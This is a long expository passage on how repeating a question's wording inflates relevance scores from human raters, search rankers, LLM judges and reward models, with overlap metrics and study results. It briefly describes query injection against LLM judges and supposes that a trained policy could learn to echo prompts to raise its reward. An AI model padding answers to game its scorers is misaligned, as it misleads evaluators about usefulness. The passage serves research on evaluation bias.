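# Echoing the prompt: how repeated wording inflates judgments of relevance

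## What echoing is, and when shared words are real evidence

Echoing is repeating a question's wording in a response or document when the repetition adds no information. For example, someone asks, "How do I stop my basil plant from wilting?" and reads, "To stop your basil plant from wilting, there are several things to consider." The sentence repeats every important word of the question but doesn't tell the reader what to do. Echoes matter because people and software treat shared words as a sign that a text answers a question, so repetition can raise a text's score without making it more useful. Researchers have measured this best in passage retrieval, the task of finding a paragraph in a large collection that answers a query, and the evidence for chat responses is much thinner.

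The user writes the question as a search query or a chatbot prompt. In search, a retriever selects candidate documents, and a slower model, the reranker, often improves their order. In a chatbot, a language model writes the response, and researchers call this model the policy when they train it to get high scores. A human rater may supply the scores by grading a text or picking the better of two. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to do the same grading. A reward model learns from many pairwise choices to give any response a single number.

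Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, set out the usual form of a reward model. If two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a query $q$ receive rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the model's estimate of the chance that people prefer the first is

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid q) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A lead of one point in reward corresponds to a 73% chance that a response is preferred. These rewards are then used to train other models. In one set of experiments, a reward model scored five responses to each prompt, and a language model learned from the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Errors in the reward model can therefore carry over to the language model.

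### Relevance, topic and wording

Relevance is the degree to which a text meets the need behind a question. Information scientists have used the word more loosely, and Saracevic (2007), reviewing some thirty years of work, distinguished five kinds. System relevance holds between a query and whatever an algorithm retrieves for it. Topical relevance holds between the subject of the query and the subject of the text. Cognitive relevance depends on what the user already knows, so novelty counts towards it. Situational relevance depends on whether the text helps with the task at hand, and affective relevance depends on the user's goals and satisfaction. Meeting the need behind a question is mostly situational relevance, with some cognitive relevance.

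Saracevic called topical relevance on its own "weak relevance" and thought retrieval systems construct this kind because most of them organize documents and queries around words. Such systems use shared words as a sign of shared topic, and shared topic as a sign that a document will help the user.

Both steps can fail, as the basil question shows. Leaving out function words such as "how" and "from", it has four content words (stop, basil, plant, wilting). The sentence "Our stop at the Basil Street power plant left us wilting in the heat" contains all four but is about a bus trip. The echo also contains all four and is on the right topic, but offers no advice. "Water it when the top inch of soil is dry" contains none of them, yet it is the only one of the three that gives the gardener something to do. It may not be the whole answer, since basil wilts for several reasons.

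In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested LLM judges with a similar set of sentences for each of many search queries. For the query "do goldfish grow", the first sentence gave the answer in other words, describing orange cyprinids that go on increasing in size throughout their lives. The second repeated the query's words without its meaning, stating that the terms "goldfish" and "grow" appear together as an example of word grouping. The third was the bare query. Placing a query inside a passage that does not answer it is an attack known in the retrieval literature as query injection. They put each sentence at the start of a passage that both human assessors and the models had marked as non-relevant. The bare query often raised such passages to the top grade, though much more for some models than for others.

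Missing a useful text because it lacks the query's words is an older concern, which query expansion is meant to address. *Query Expansion Using Term Distribution and Term Association* (2013) explains that a keyword system may miss a relevant document because the document and the query name the same concept differently, and that adding related terms to the query makes a match more likely. A scorer that relies on shared words can therefore underrate the watering advice as well as overrate the echo.

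### Measuring the overlap

Lexical overlap is the share of words, or of word sequences, that two texts have in common. The simplest measures count shared words and differ only in the denominator. If a prompt and a response share $m$ words, then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{m}{\text{words in the prompt}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{m}{\text{words in the response}},$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

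F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. The reading-comprehension dataset *SQuAD* (2016) used it to score answers, treating each text as an unordered bag of tokens (words or pieces of words). *BOS Summary* (2026) still uses it, after converting text to lowercase and removing punctuation and articles.

In both works, the second text is a correct answer written in advance. If the prompt replaces that answer, the same calculation measures how much of the prompt's wording the response repeats. The two uses are easy to confuse because the calculation is the same, but only the first has anything to do with correctness.

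The choice of denominator can change an overlap score substantially. Shinoda and colleagues divide the number of tokens common to the query and response by the number of tokens in the response, which is essentially precision. The basil echo is 13 words long and shares five words with the prompt (the four content words and "from"), so its precision is 5/13, or 0.38. If the response keeps the echo and adds 117 words of advice that use none of the prompt's words, precision falls to 0.04, while recall stays at 5/9. If a study finds that a scorer's ratings don't depend on overlap measured as precision, that result may reflect response length.

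Counting single words also misses phrasing. Lin's *ROUGE* (2004) introduced a family of measures for grading automatic summaries that account for word order in two ways. ROUGE-N is recall over sequences of $N$ consecutive words, so ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Lin takes "police killed the gunman" as the reference. "Police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share one word pair with it, so ROUGE-2 scores them equally. ROUGE-L improves on this by giving the first 0.75 and the second 0.5, though 0.5 is still high for a sentence that reverses who killed whom.

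The longest copied span is stricter, since it allows no gaps. In the basil echo it is "basil plant from wilting", four words, because the change from "my" to "your" breaks the run. Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, a dataset of news summaries, went a step further and used all the copied spans. A greedy procedure walks through the summary and marks the longest stretch at each point that also occurs in the article. If $F$ is the set of copied stretches and $|S|$ the length of the summary, then

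$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{f \in F} |f|, \qquad \text{density} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{f \in F} |f|^2.$$

Their example is a ten-word summary that copies one stretch of three words and another of four. Its coverage is 7/10 and its density is (9 + 16)/10, or 2.5. Because density squares the length of each stretch, one long quotation counts for more than the same words copied in shorter pieces.

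The table applies these measures to the three basil sentences, with the prompt as the text for comparison and every word counted, articles included.

| Measure | Echo | Watering advice | Bus trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content words of the prompt present | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Word recall (ROUGE-1) | 0.56 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Word precision | 0.38 | 0 | 0.29 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.35 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
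| ROUGE-L, as recall | 0.56 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Longest copied span, in words | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Density | 1.31 | 0 | 0.29 |

ROUGE-2 and the span measures separate the echo from the bus trip quite well, so they detect echo better than plain recall does. The useful sentence does not rank above the echo or the bus trip in any row.

Embedding similarity works on another principle. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, and the usual score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

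$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

*Remedies against the Vocabulary Gap in Information Retrieval* (2017) developed vector spaces of this sort so that a document could match a query without containing its terms. The watering advice can therefore score well against the basil question without sharing any words with it. But vectors are close largely because their texts share a topic. The echo is also about wilting basil, so it would probably be closer to the question than the advice is. Embeddings do much to solve the problem of different words for one concept, but they don't measure whether a text is useful.

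### Why overlap is informative at first

None of this makes it foolish to look at shared words. People who answer a question usually have to name the things it is about, and a text on some other subject usually does not name them. Bayes' rule shows how much that is worth. Suppose, with figures invented for the purpose, that half of all answers are relevant, and that 80% of the relevant ones and 40% of the irrelevant ones have high overlap with the question. Then

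$$P(\text{relevant} \mid \text{high overlap}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.4}{0.6} \approx 67\%.$$

A rater who knows only that an answer has high overlap should move from 50% to 67%. If the answer has low overlap, the rater should move from 50% to 25%, by the same calculation with 20% and 60%. Any rater who judges by shared words therefore starts with that lower estimate for the watering advice.

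The result of this calculation depends on the ratio of the two rates, 80 to 40. If irrelevant answers start to echo 60% of the time, the probability that a high-overlap answer is relevant drops to 57%. When the two rates are equal, whatever their level, the probability returns to 50%, where it stood before the rater looked. This happens, for example, when every answer echoes. A rater who still uses 67% would then expect 67 good answers in a batch of 100 high-overlap ones and get 50.

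So the rule of thumb can work for years and then fail because the answers have changed, even if the rater hasn't. The answers may change because they come from a policy whose training favours whatever scores well, though experiments are needed to test whether training has that effect in practice.

The calculation also assumes that overlap is the rater's only evidence. A rater who has read the basil answer and knows enough about plants to judge it learns nothing more from counting the words it shares with the prompt. Overlap should influence a score only when the rater is reading hurriedly or doesn't know the subject well enough to judge the answer. Any effect of overlap on a careful, competent rater's scores is an error, however well shared words predict relevance across the population.

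### The overlap effect

To say that repetition inflates a score is to make a causal claim: the same content would have scored lower without the echo. The quantity at stake is the overlap effect,

$$E[\text{score} \mid \text{echo added, content fixed}] - E[\text{score} \mid \text{no echo, content fixed}],$$

where $E$ stands for an average over many questions and answers. One pair in that average might be "Water it when the top inch of soil is dry" and "To stop your basil plant from wilting, water it when the top inch of soil is dry". The advice is identical. If a judge gives the first a 6 and the second a 7, the difference for this pair is one point. Seven words of added text could have raised the score through length alone, so the fairer comparison is with a matched control, a version that opens with seven words of something else, such as "As many people with gardens will know".

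Comparing the average scores of high-overlap and low-overlap answers without pairing them can be misleading, because relevant answers may also share more words with the prompt. Suppose a perfect judge scores the answers in the last example, giving 1 to every relevant answer and 0 to every irrelevant one, regardless of wording. High-overlap answers will average 0.67 and low-overlap answers 0.25. The gap of 0.42 comes entirely from relevance, and the overlap effect is zero.

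The error can also run the other way, because a real effect can vanish from the averages if echoes cluster in weak answers. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, asked 14 language models for answers as concise as possible and found that the wordy responses contained less of the correct answer than the short ones did, by 27.61% on one dataset. Repeating the question was one of the five forms of wordiness they catalogued. Suppose that 40% of relevant answers and 60% of irrelevant ones contain an echo, half of all answers are relevant, and a judge gives 1 for relevance plus a bonus of 0.2 for any echo. Answers with an echo average 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, the same as answers without one, so echoes and scores are uncorrelated even though the overlap effect is 0.2.

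Research on summarization ran into the same problem. *Faithful or Extractive?* (2021) reported that systems that copied more from the source article also scored higher on automatic measures of faithfulness, so a higher score did not show whether a system had become more faithful or had only copied more.

The definition above is a case of what statisticians call an average treatment effect. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, apply the idea to reward models. For an attribute that a response either has or lacks, they define the effect as

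$$E[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))],$$

where $R$ is the reward, $X$ the prompt, and $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are versions of one response with and without the attribute, alike in every other respect. Their illustration of a misleading average concerns sentiment. If the negative texts in a dataset also happen to contain more typos, a reward model that dislikes typos and is blind to sentiment will appear to prefer positive texts.

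They also point out that adding an attribute to responses that lack it can change the average reward by a different amount than removing it from responses that have it. For echo, the effect of adding matters if writers might start padding their answers, and the effect of removing matters if an editor proposes to strip the padding out. To measure either effect, experimenters have to create a second version of a text by insertion or rewriting, because no naturally written one exists.

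### When restating the question is useful

A positive overlap effect is a fault in the scorer only if the repeated words served no purpose, and quite often they do serve one. For example, they can help clarify an ambiguous question. Someone who asks why the basil keeps "going down" may mean that it wilts or that something is eating it. A reply that begins "If you mean that the leaves are drooping" lets the user catch a wrong guess before acting on it, and such an opening is useful even when it reuses the user's own words.

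Restating the question can also make an answer readable by itself. For *MS MARCO* (2016), a dataset of questions people typed into Bing, human editors rewrote some of the answers as "well-formed" answers. *Multi-span Style Extraction for Generative Reading Comprehension* (2020) says a natural speaker should be able to read and understand such an answer without further context. *Multi-style Generative Reading Comprehension* (2019) gives the example of the query "tablespoon in cup", for which the concise answer is "16" and the well-formed one is "There are 16 tablespoons in a cup." Across the dataset, well-formed answers average 16.6 words and concise ones 13.1.

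Whether the extra words about tablespoons and cups count as an echo depends on the reader. They add nothing for the person who has just typed the query, but someone who hears the answer from a speaker across the kitchen, or finds it in a saved note a month later, needs them. Zhang and colleagues treat a response as verbose if it can be compressed without losing meaning, so by their test the sentence is verbose for the first reader but not for the second. Anyone writing a rule against repetition therefore has to specify which reader it applies to.

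An answer may also need to repeat an exact term from the question. If a gardener asks about Fusarium wilt, a fungal disease, the answer should use the name, since "that fungus" could be any of several. Long copied spans may have the same explanation. In *PeerSum* (2022), a dataset of summaries of peer reviews, the summaries copy less of their sources overall than those in comparable datasets, but the spans they copy are longer. One suggested reason is that a reviewer's long technical term has to be copied whole. A detector that flags every long match would flag these terms too.

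### Echoing and agreeing

Echo differs from sycophancy, which concerns the user's opinions, although the two do occur together and echo is sometimes mistaken for a form of flattery. *BiasReducer* (2026), a paper on correcting reward models, describes sycophancy as a preference for responses that agree with or defer to the user instead of responding independently. It lists verbosity separately, as a preference for unnecessarily detailed or repetitive responses. If echo belongs on the list at all, it belongs under verbosity.

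Suppose the gardener adds, "I'm sure it's because I don't water it enough." The reply "Yes, that'll be it" is sycophantic if nothing supports it, but it repeats almost none of the gardener's words. The reply "You're sure it's because you don't water it enough, but soggy soil can make basil wilt too" repeats nearly the whole sentence and disagrees with it. A scorer could favour either habit without favouring the other, so correcting for one may not correct for the other. The two are hard to separate when a prompt contains an opinion, because the easiest way to agree with a sentence is to repeat it. The original basil question gives no opinion about the cause, so a response can echo it without agreeing to anything.

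## How human raters use matching words

To decide whether a page answers a question, a rater can read the page or, much more quickly, look for the question's words in it. A rater who looks for words picks out the distinctive ones in the query, checks whether the title and opening lines contain them, and gives a high grade if they do. Studies of web search suggest that people do this when they lack knowledge or time, but these studies mostly observed people at work and did not test whether adding query words to a page raised its grade. There is even less evidence for chat answers.

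Raters who are paid per judgment can earn more by scanning. In *Crowd vs. Expert*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2018) paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, five cents for each relevance judgment. At that rate, a worker who spends a minute on each page earns $3 an hour, and one who spends 20 seconds earns $9. The faster worker can still be right fairly often without understanding the answers. In the earlier example, 80% of relevant answers and 40% of irrelevant ones had high overlap with the question, so a rater who called only the high-overlap answers relevant would be right 70% of the time.

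Crowd workers look for ways to save time. Han, Maddalena and colleagues (2020), in *Crowd Worker Strategies in Relevance Judgment Tasks*, interviewed and surveyed workers and logged their clicks, keystrokes and keyboard shortcuts. Some shortcut patterns were common, and they let efficient workers finish sooner and earn more per hour. Workers therefore have a motive to scan, although keyboard shortcuts can also speed up careful work.

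### Generalists and experts

In *How evaluator domain expertise affects search result relevance judgments*, Kinney, Huffman and Zhai (2008) reported that generalist evaluators often appeared to "give up" on queries that require specialist knowledge and rely on surface features such as keyword matching. The generalists' ratings were shallow and inaccurate, and they disagreed about what the queries meant significantly more often than experts did. Chouldechova and Mease (2013), who summarize the study in *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, write that the queries concerned computer programming and biomedicine, and that the generalists seemed to focus too much on how prominent the query's keywords were.

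Technical queries encourage raters to rely on matching words, because the words may be the only thing a generalist can check. For the query "aspirin after heart attack", a doctor knows that a page about acetylsalicylic acid and myocardial infarction is on exactly this subject. A rater who doesn't know those terms may reject it and give a better grade to a page that repeats "aspirin" and "heart attack" but has no medical advice.

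Comparing experts with generalists can show that generalists rely on matching words, but it can't measure how much those words affect their judgments. Experts also know more about the subject, so generalists would still make some of their errors even if they ignored keywords completely.

To study what people know about their own questions, Chouldechova and Mease had paid assessors in the United States contribute 23,530 queries from their own Google search histories over 19 weeks. For each query, they built two lists of ten results. One list was better on average, usually because it kept Google's order while the other changed it. The query's owner and five other assessors, without being shown whose query it was, each chose the list they would prefer if they had issued it. In all five experiments with a known better list, owners preferred that list more strongly than the other assessors did.

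One of the five concerns word matching. The experimenters took queries of at least five words and produced the worse list of results by searching without the third word, so that "Chase Freedom Mastercard double warranty" lost "Mastercard". Counting matching words should have helped raters pick the better list, since it came from a search for all the words. The owners still did better than the non-owners, probably because they knew something about their own needs that nobody could have learned by comparing the results with the query.

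### What people look at and what they click

In *Understanding Reading Attention Distribution during Relevance Judgement*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2018) conclude that readers respond to many signals other than query terms. They based this on a laboratory study that recorded people's eye movements while they assessed documents and marked the relevant text. In models built to predict where readers' attention would go, features unrelated to the query made better predictions than features based on it. Li and colleagues also describe reading in two stages, in which a reader forms a preliminary judgment and then continues reading with that judgment in mind.

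This counts against the simplest account of scanning, but the time a reader spends on a text doesn't necessarily show how much it affects the grade. A reader can spend ten seconds on a long paragraph and half a second on a title that matches the query, and still decide mainly by the title. People in a laboratory may also read more patiently than workers who earn five cents a page.

Search users have even less information than raters, because they choose a result before seeing the page. Clarke, Agichtein and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Caption Features on Clickthrough Patterns in Web Search*, studied these choices in the logs of Microsoft's Windows Live search engine. All else being equal, people tend to click the higher of two results, so the researchers looked for "clickthrough inversions", in which a result gets more clicks than the one directly above it. To find out what favoured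 the lower result, they compared nearly 5,000 inversions with a similar set of pairs in which the upper result got more clicks.

The percentages in the table cover only pairs in which the two results differed on the feature in question. Each is the share of those pairs in which the lower result had the advantage.

| Advantage of the lower result | Inversions | Ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|
| More of the query's terms in its title | 58.8% | 48.5% |
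| Title begins with the whole query | 53.1% | 45.5% |
| Whole query appears as a phrase in the title, snippet or address | 57.3% | 50.2% |
| More of the query's terms in its title and snippet together | 59.2% | 55.4% |

The first three differences are statistically significant and the fourth is not. In the first row, the odds that the lower result had the better-matching title were about 1.5 times as high among inversions as among ordinary pairs. Title matches seem to matter more than matches spread across the title and snippet, as one would expect of people who glance at a list.

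More relevant pages might also have titles that match the query better. To see how much relevance explains inversions, Clarke and colleagues examined 355 other inversions for which independent assessors had graded both pages. The lower result was more relevant in 33.5% of them, the pages were equally relevant in 37.7%, and people had preferred the less relevant page in 28.7%. Relevance therefore can't account for most inversions. It could still account for part of the gap in titles, because the researchers matched the pairs in the larger comparison by position and number of clicks, not by relevance.

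Changing the typeface avoids that problem, since bolding makes a matching word more prominent without altering the page or its wording. A blog post, *Google on presentation bias in search* (2010), describes a Google paper, *Beyond Position Bias*, that used A/B tests to examine how bolding terms in titles and abstracts changes click rates. According to the post, the paper explores how much people click on eye-catching results instead of looking for the most relevant ones, and shows how hard it is for Google to infer satisfaction from clicks. A click reflects only what someone expected of a page, so none of this work shows that a rater who has read the page would still overrate it.

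### Careful raters and irrelevant cues

Raters who see the whole document can also be swayed by information that has no bearing on relevance. *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Eickhoff, 2018) tested this with documents from three public collections, half of them relevant. Besides the title and text, some workers saw the document's age, its length and an unexplained random number called the "k-Index". Workers called 58% of documents relevant when these fields were absent and 59% when all the fields had values. When the fields read "unknown", the figure dropped to 44%, whether or not the documents were relevant.

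In a second experiment, on first impressions, workers guessed a document's relevance from the three fields alone, then saw the title and text and could revise their guess. Their final accuracy was 67%, against 81% for workers who saw everything at once. Workers who saw the title and text before the extra fields lost no accuracy, so the harm came from committing too early. A title that repeats the query could create a first impression in the same way, though Eickhoff did not test matching words. The same design would work well for testing this, with a title that echoes the query in place of the k-Index.

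Training might help raters resist such cues, but trained raters' grades can still vary for reasons unrelated to relevance. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) found that the time of day affected how judges graded results for Microsoft's search engine, Bing. These judges had read tens of pages of guidelines and passed a test. Auditors checked their work, and they earned an hourly wage, so they gained little by rushing. On a 100-point scale, their scores were almost two points above average at two in the afternoon and much lower between two and six in the morning. Two versions of a search engine usually differ by at most a few points on the same scale, so the hour at which judges worked could obscure a real improvement.

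Scores also rose by about one point for every hour a judge kept working, while judges spent less and less time on each label. Thomas and colleagues think the cause is fatigue, since a tired judge finds it easier to assume that a document is adequate than to check it thoroughly. They expect larger effects among workers with less training and more reason to hurry. These figures don't directly measure the effect of wording, but a judge who has stopped checking thoroughly must rely on whatever is easy to see, including matching words.

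### How much the shortcut matters

Defenders of crowd labels can point out that matching words often do help people judge relevance. Clarke and colleagues cite an experiment by Tombros and Sanderson in which 20 people searched newspaper articles. Participants were better at recognizing relevant articles from snippets alone when the snippets were sentences chosen for their query terms rather than the articles' first few sentences. Sentences chosen this way show how the article uses the query terms, which is much better evidence of relevance than their mere presence.

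The more important defence is that imperfect relevance labels can still show which of several search systems is best, which is what researchers mostly use them for. Errors that affect all the systems alike do little harm to that comparison. Kutlu and colleagues collected five crowd judgments for each of 4,991 documents from TREC, an annual evaluation of search systems run by the US standards institute NIST. The majority vote matched NIST's own assessors 80% of the time, yet the crowd labels ranked the systems in almost the same order as NIST's labels for the same documents. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.947, where 1 means an identical order and researchers conventionally accept 0.9 as reliable. When the researchers put random errors into 20% of NIST's labels, the correlation averaged 0.882, so the crowd's disagreements changed the ranking less than the same number of random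 errors did.

NIST's official assessors were not always right either. Two of the researchers read 200 documents on which the crowd and NIST disagreed. They sided with NIST on 51.5% and thought NIST had made a mistake on 21.5%. They attributed another 20% to subjective considerations, such as how relevant a document must be to count as relevant. Kutlu and colleagues therefore reject the assumption that a crowd worker who disagrees with a trained assessor must be lazy or dishonest.

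This is good evidence that crowd labels can rank search systems, but weaker evidence that the labels are free of an overlap effect. The workers had to copy two or three sentences from each document to justify their judgment, which must have discouraged them from only scanning. The topics were also general, unlike the programming and biomedical queries that Kinney's generalists struggled to judge. If trained assessors and crowd workers both overrate matching words, comparing the two groups will not reveal the error they share.

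The argument that errors cancel out also requires systems to echo the query about equally often. Suppose raters give half a point too much to any document that echoes the query. If 30% of every system's documents do so, each system gains 0.15 points on average and their order stays the same. If 90% of one system's documents do so, that system gains 0.45 points and may overtake a better one. Labels that compare ordinary systems fairly may therefore favor a system that has learned to echo.

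### Replies that resemble the user's message

In a conversation the rater is often the user, who wrote the very words that a reply might repeat. See, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *What makes a good conversation?*, came close to testing whether users reward this. They used a small chatbot of that period, which made small talk with crowd workers and built its replies one word at a time. To make a reply resemble the user's last message $\ell$, they adjusted the score of each candidate word $w$:

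$$\text{score}(w) = \log P(w) + \lambda \cos(w, \ell).$$

Here $P(w)$ is the probability the chatbot assigns to the word, and the cosine measures how similar the word's meaning is to the message's. A positive weight $\lambda$ favours related words and a negative one discourages them. When the user asked about going for coffee, the unadjusted chatbot mentioned playing the piano. With a weight of 5 it mentioned Starbucks, and with a weight of 11 it produced little more than a list of drinks.

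More than 100 workers evaluated each version of the chatbot. After six turns they rated, among other things, how much they had enjoyed the conversation, whether the chatbot paid attention and whether it made sense. The table gives their scores on a scale from 1 to 4, each with an uncertainty of about 0.1.

| Weight $\lambda$ | Average similarity to the user's message | Enjoyment | Paying attention | Making sense |
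|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −0.09 | 2.45 | 2.73 | 3.12 |
| 0 | 0.14 | 2.97 | 3.21 | 3.70 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 2.83 | 3.13 | 3.41 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 2.42 | 2.90 | 3.12 |
| 13 | 0.73 | 2.06 | 2.49 | 2.63 |

No weight did better than zero. This surprised the researchers, who had read 100 examples and thought that a weight of 5 made the chatbot less likely to ignore the user. The workers rated the chatbot a slightly worse listener at that weight. See and colleagues suggest that, compared with them, the workers had less patience with slightly nonsensical replies and more patience with generic, unrelated ones. The drop at high weights probably has more to do with the word lists than with similarity itself.

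The experiment varied similarity of meaning while preventing literal echo. Without a rule against it, the chatbot parroted the user, so in all five versions the researchers stopped it from using any pair of consecutive words that the user had already used. This rule also provides some unplanned evidence about echo. In the ordinary version of the chatbot, which lacked the rule, 9.55% of word pairs repeated the user's, compared with 5.10% in the human conversations. The rule cut this to zero. With the rule in place and $\lambda$ at zero, the enjoyment score was 2.97 instead of 2.82, and the score for paying attention was 3.21 instead of 3.10. These results give no sign that users missed the echo, but the differences are small relative to the uncertainty, and the new version also stopped the chatbot from repeating word pairs within a message, though it had rarely done that.

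### Repeating an order

Experiments in restaurants suggest the opposite. In van Baaren (2003), *Mimicry for money*, a waitress repeated the orders of half her customers word for word. A second experiment also measured the average tip beforehand, and customers whose words she repeated tipped more than that average. ABC News' *Are You a Good Tipper?* reported that servers who repeated orders earned almost double, but it described a group of 59 waitstaff, while the paper's first experiment had one waitress, so that figure may be unreliable.

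Customers might also tip more because repeating an order assures them that the server heard it correctly. Van Baaren tested this explanation in a later Dutch study by having some waitresses paraphrase the order or write it down in front of the customer. Verbatim repetition still brought larger tips. Since a paraphrase carries the same information, the exact wording seems to have made the difference. Van Baaren's explanation is that people feel more comfortable with those who behave as they do, usually without noticing the imitation.

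Tips are a disputed measure even of service quality. The Dutch study treats them as a fairly firm sign of how pleased customers were, because restaurants in the Netherlands already add a service charge to the bill. *My CQ Articles on Tipping* (2016) tells American restaurant managers to stop using tips to measure customer satisfaction or a server's performance, and lists fourteen ways servers can increase their tips. Relevance judgments differ from tips because a chatbot user who doesn't know the answer may have no way to check it, whereas a diner who likes a waitress for repeating the order can still notice that the wrong dish has arrived. If liking does affect relevance judgments, it will probably matter most when the user can't tell whether the answer is right.

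### Preferences for modern chat answers

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have shown people the same chat answer with and without a restatement of their question. The claim that restating the question makes today's labelers prefer an answer is therefore an inference, mostly from studies of search raters and restaurant customers. Labelers have preferred summaries copied from an article, but that is not the same as repeating a prompt.

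Recent work makes it plausible that something besides content affects these labels. *Worth the Wait?* (2026), a study of response times and the gradual display of text, had visitors vote between pairs of chatbot answers. Some answers were replays of ones the same model had already given to the same prompt. Replays won 22% of the 474 decisive votes against fresh answers. They also received 62% fewer thumbs-up than fresh answers from the same model to the same prompt. The wording can hardly be the reason, since every replay was once a fresh answer.

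Tone also affects people's preferences. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) tested verdicts on whether someone asking for advice was in the wrong. People preferred versions rewritten to sound more receptive, with the same verdict and reasons. When the verdict went against the asker, this preference was about four times as strong for rewritten human comments as for rewritten model responses, perhaps because models already sound receptive. Repeating part of what the other person said is one easy way to sound receptive, so restatement may have contributed to the effect, but so may politeness or hedging.

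Users also complain about surplus words. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) searched written feedback on AI responses for requests to be briefer, including complaints of "waffling", "rambling" and "padding". An opening that restates the question could provoke such complaints. If it pleases some users and irritates others, its average effect on preference labels could be small even if it changes many individual votes.

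## Search rankers that reward repeated query terms

Early search engines judged a page much as a hurried rater does, by looking for the query's words, because counting words was a practical way to compare a query with millions of documents. Newer rankers also compare meanings, but many still give higher scores to text that repeats the query. The evidence for this effect is much stronger than for human raters, because researchers can insert a query into a passage, leave the rest unchanged and measure how far the passage rises in the ranking.

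### Counting words with BM25

The standard word-counting ranker is BM25, which researchers at City University in London developed in the 1980s and 1990s. It gives a document $d$ the following score for a query $q$:

$$\text{score}(q,d) = \sum_{t \in q} \text{IDF}(t) \cdot \frac{f\,(k_1+1)}{f + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}$$

Here $f$ is the number of times the term $t$ occurs in the document, $|d|$ is the document's length, and $L$ is the average document length in the collection. Whoever runs the search engine chooses $k_1$ and $b$.

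IDF stands for inverse document frequency, which gives rare words more weight. If $n$ of the $N$ documents contain a word, a common formula for its weight is $\ln\frac{N-n+0.5}{n+0.5}$. In a collection of a million documents, a word that occurs in 100 of them has a weight of 9.2, and a word that occurs in 100,000 has a weight of 2.2.

The fraction after the IDF determines how much repetition counts. With $k_1 = 1.2$ and $b = 0$, one occurrence of a term contributes 1.0 times its weight, two contribute 1.38 and ten contribute 1.96. The contribution stays below 2.2 times the weight however often the term appears. This levelling off is called saturation. The rationale is that a repeated word suggests the document is about whatever the word names, and once that is clear, further repetitions add little evidence. In the example above, endless repetition of the common word would add at most 4.8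 to the score, about half of what the rare word adds by appearing once.

The setting $b$ controls how much the score is adjusted for document length. A long document may repeat a word because its author is wordy or because it covers more ground, and only wordiness justifies discounting the repetition. Search engines therefore usually set $b$ between 0.5 and 0.8 as a compromise. When $b$ is 0.75, one occurrence in a document of twice the average length contributes 0.71 times the term's weight instead of 1.0.

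The BM25 formula doesn't measure whether a sentence answers the query. Of the three basil sentences, the echo and the bus trip contain the same four content words and are almost equally long, so they get similar scores. The watering advice scores zero. Saturation limits how much a writer can gain by repeating a word, but copying the whole query once already gives each of its terms 1.0 of a possible 2.2.

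### Keyword stuffing

BM25's designers introduced saturation to model how ordinary writers use words, not to counter keyword stuffing, the practice of filling a page with search terms to raise its rank. They had published the idea by 1994, and the earliest known use of the word "spamdexing", for tricking search engines in this way, dates from 1996. Their formula turned out to limit stuffing too, and web search engines added other defenses as spammers adapted.

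*Web Spam Taxonomy* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) reports that search engines at the time used various forms of TF-IDF, which multiplies a term's share of the words on a page by a measure of the term's rarity (IDF). In the paper's example, "apple" makes up 6 of a page's 30 words and has an IDF of 10, so it contributes 0.2 × 10 = 2 to the page's score. If a spammer adds "apple" 18 more times, it makes up half the page and contributes 5, two and a half times as much. Under BM25 with the settings above, going from 6 occurrences to 24 raises the term's contribution by only 14%.

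Spammers also put terms in titles, web addresses and meta tags, which are descriptions in a page's code that readers don't see. They abused meta tags so heavily that search engines gave the tags low priority or ignored them. Some engines filtered out plain repetition, and spammers responded by scattering their terms through articles copied from other sites.

Links from other pages were harder for a page's author to fake than the page's own text. Brin and Page's *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* presented Google in 1998 as a prototype that made heavy use of the structure of hypertext. Spammers then faked links too, by building networks of pages that linked to one another.

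Google still lists keyword stuffing in its spam policies. In 2018, Search Engine Roundtable quoted Google's John Mueller as saying that search engines have had a lot of practice at ignoring it. He added that a stuffed page may still be valuable enough to include in the results. Ignoring the repetition rather than removing the page makes sense if the page also answers the question.

### How neural rankers compare texts

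A dense retriever represents the query and each passage as single vectors, then ranks passages by how similar their vectors are to the query's. It computes the passage vectors before anyone searches, which makes searching fast but means that each vector has to represent the whole passage without taking the query into account. Some retrievers average the vectors of the passage's individual words, so a name that appears three times affects the result more than a name that appears once, and unrelated sentences dilute the effect of both.

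The rerankers discussed here read the query and passage together, so they can compare each word in the query with each word in the passage. Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025) traced this comparison inside MiniLM, a small reranker, in *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*. They added a word to a passage and followed its influence on the score through the model's attention heads, the components that move information between words. For example, they appended either "Quebec" or "Toronto" to "Quebec is a small city in Canada".

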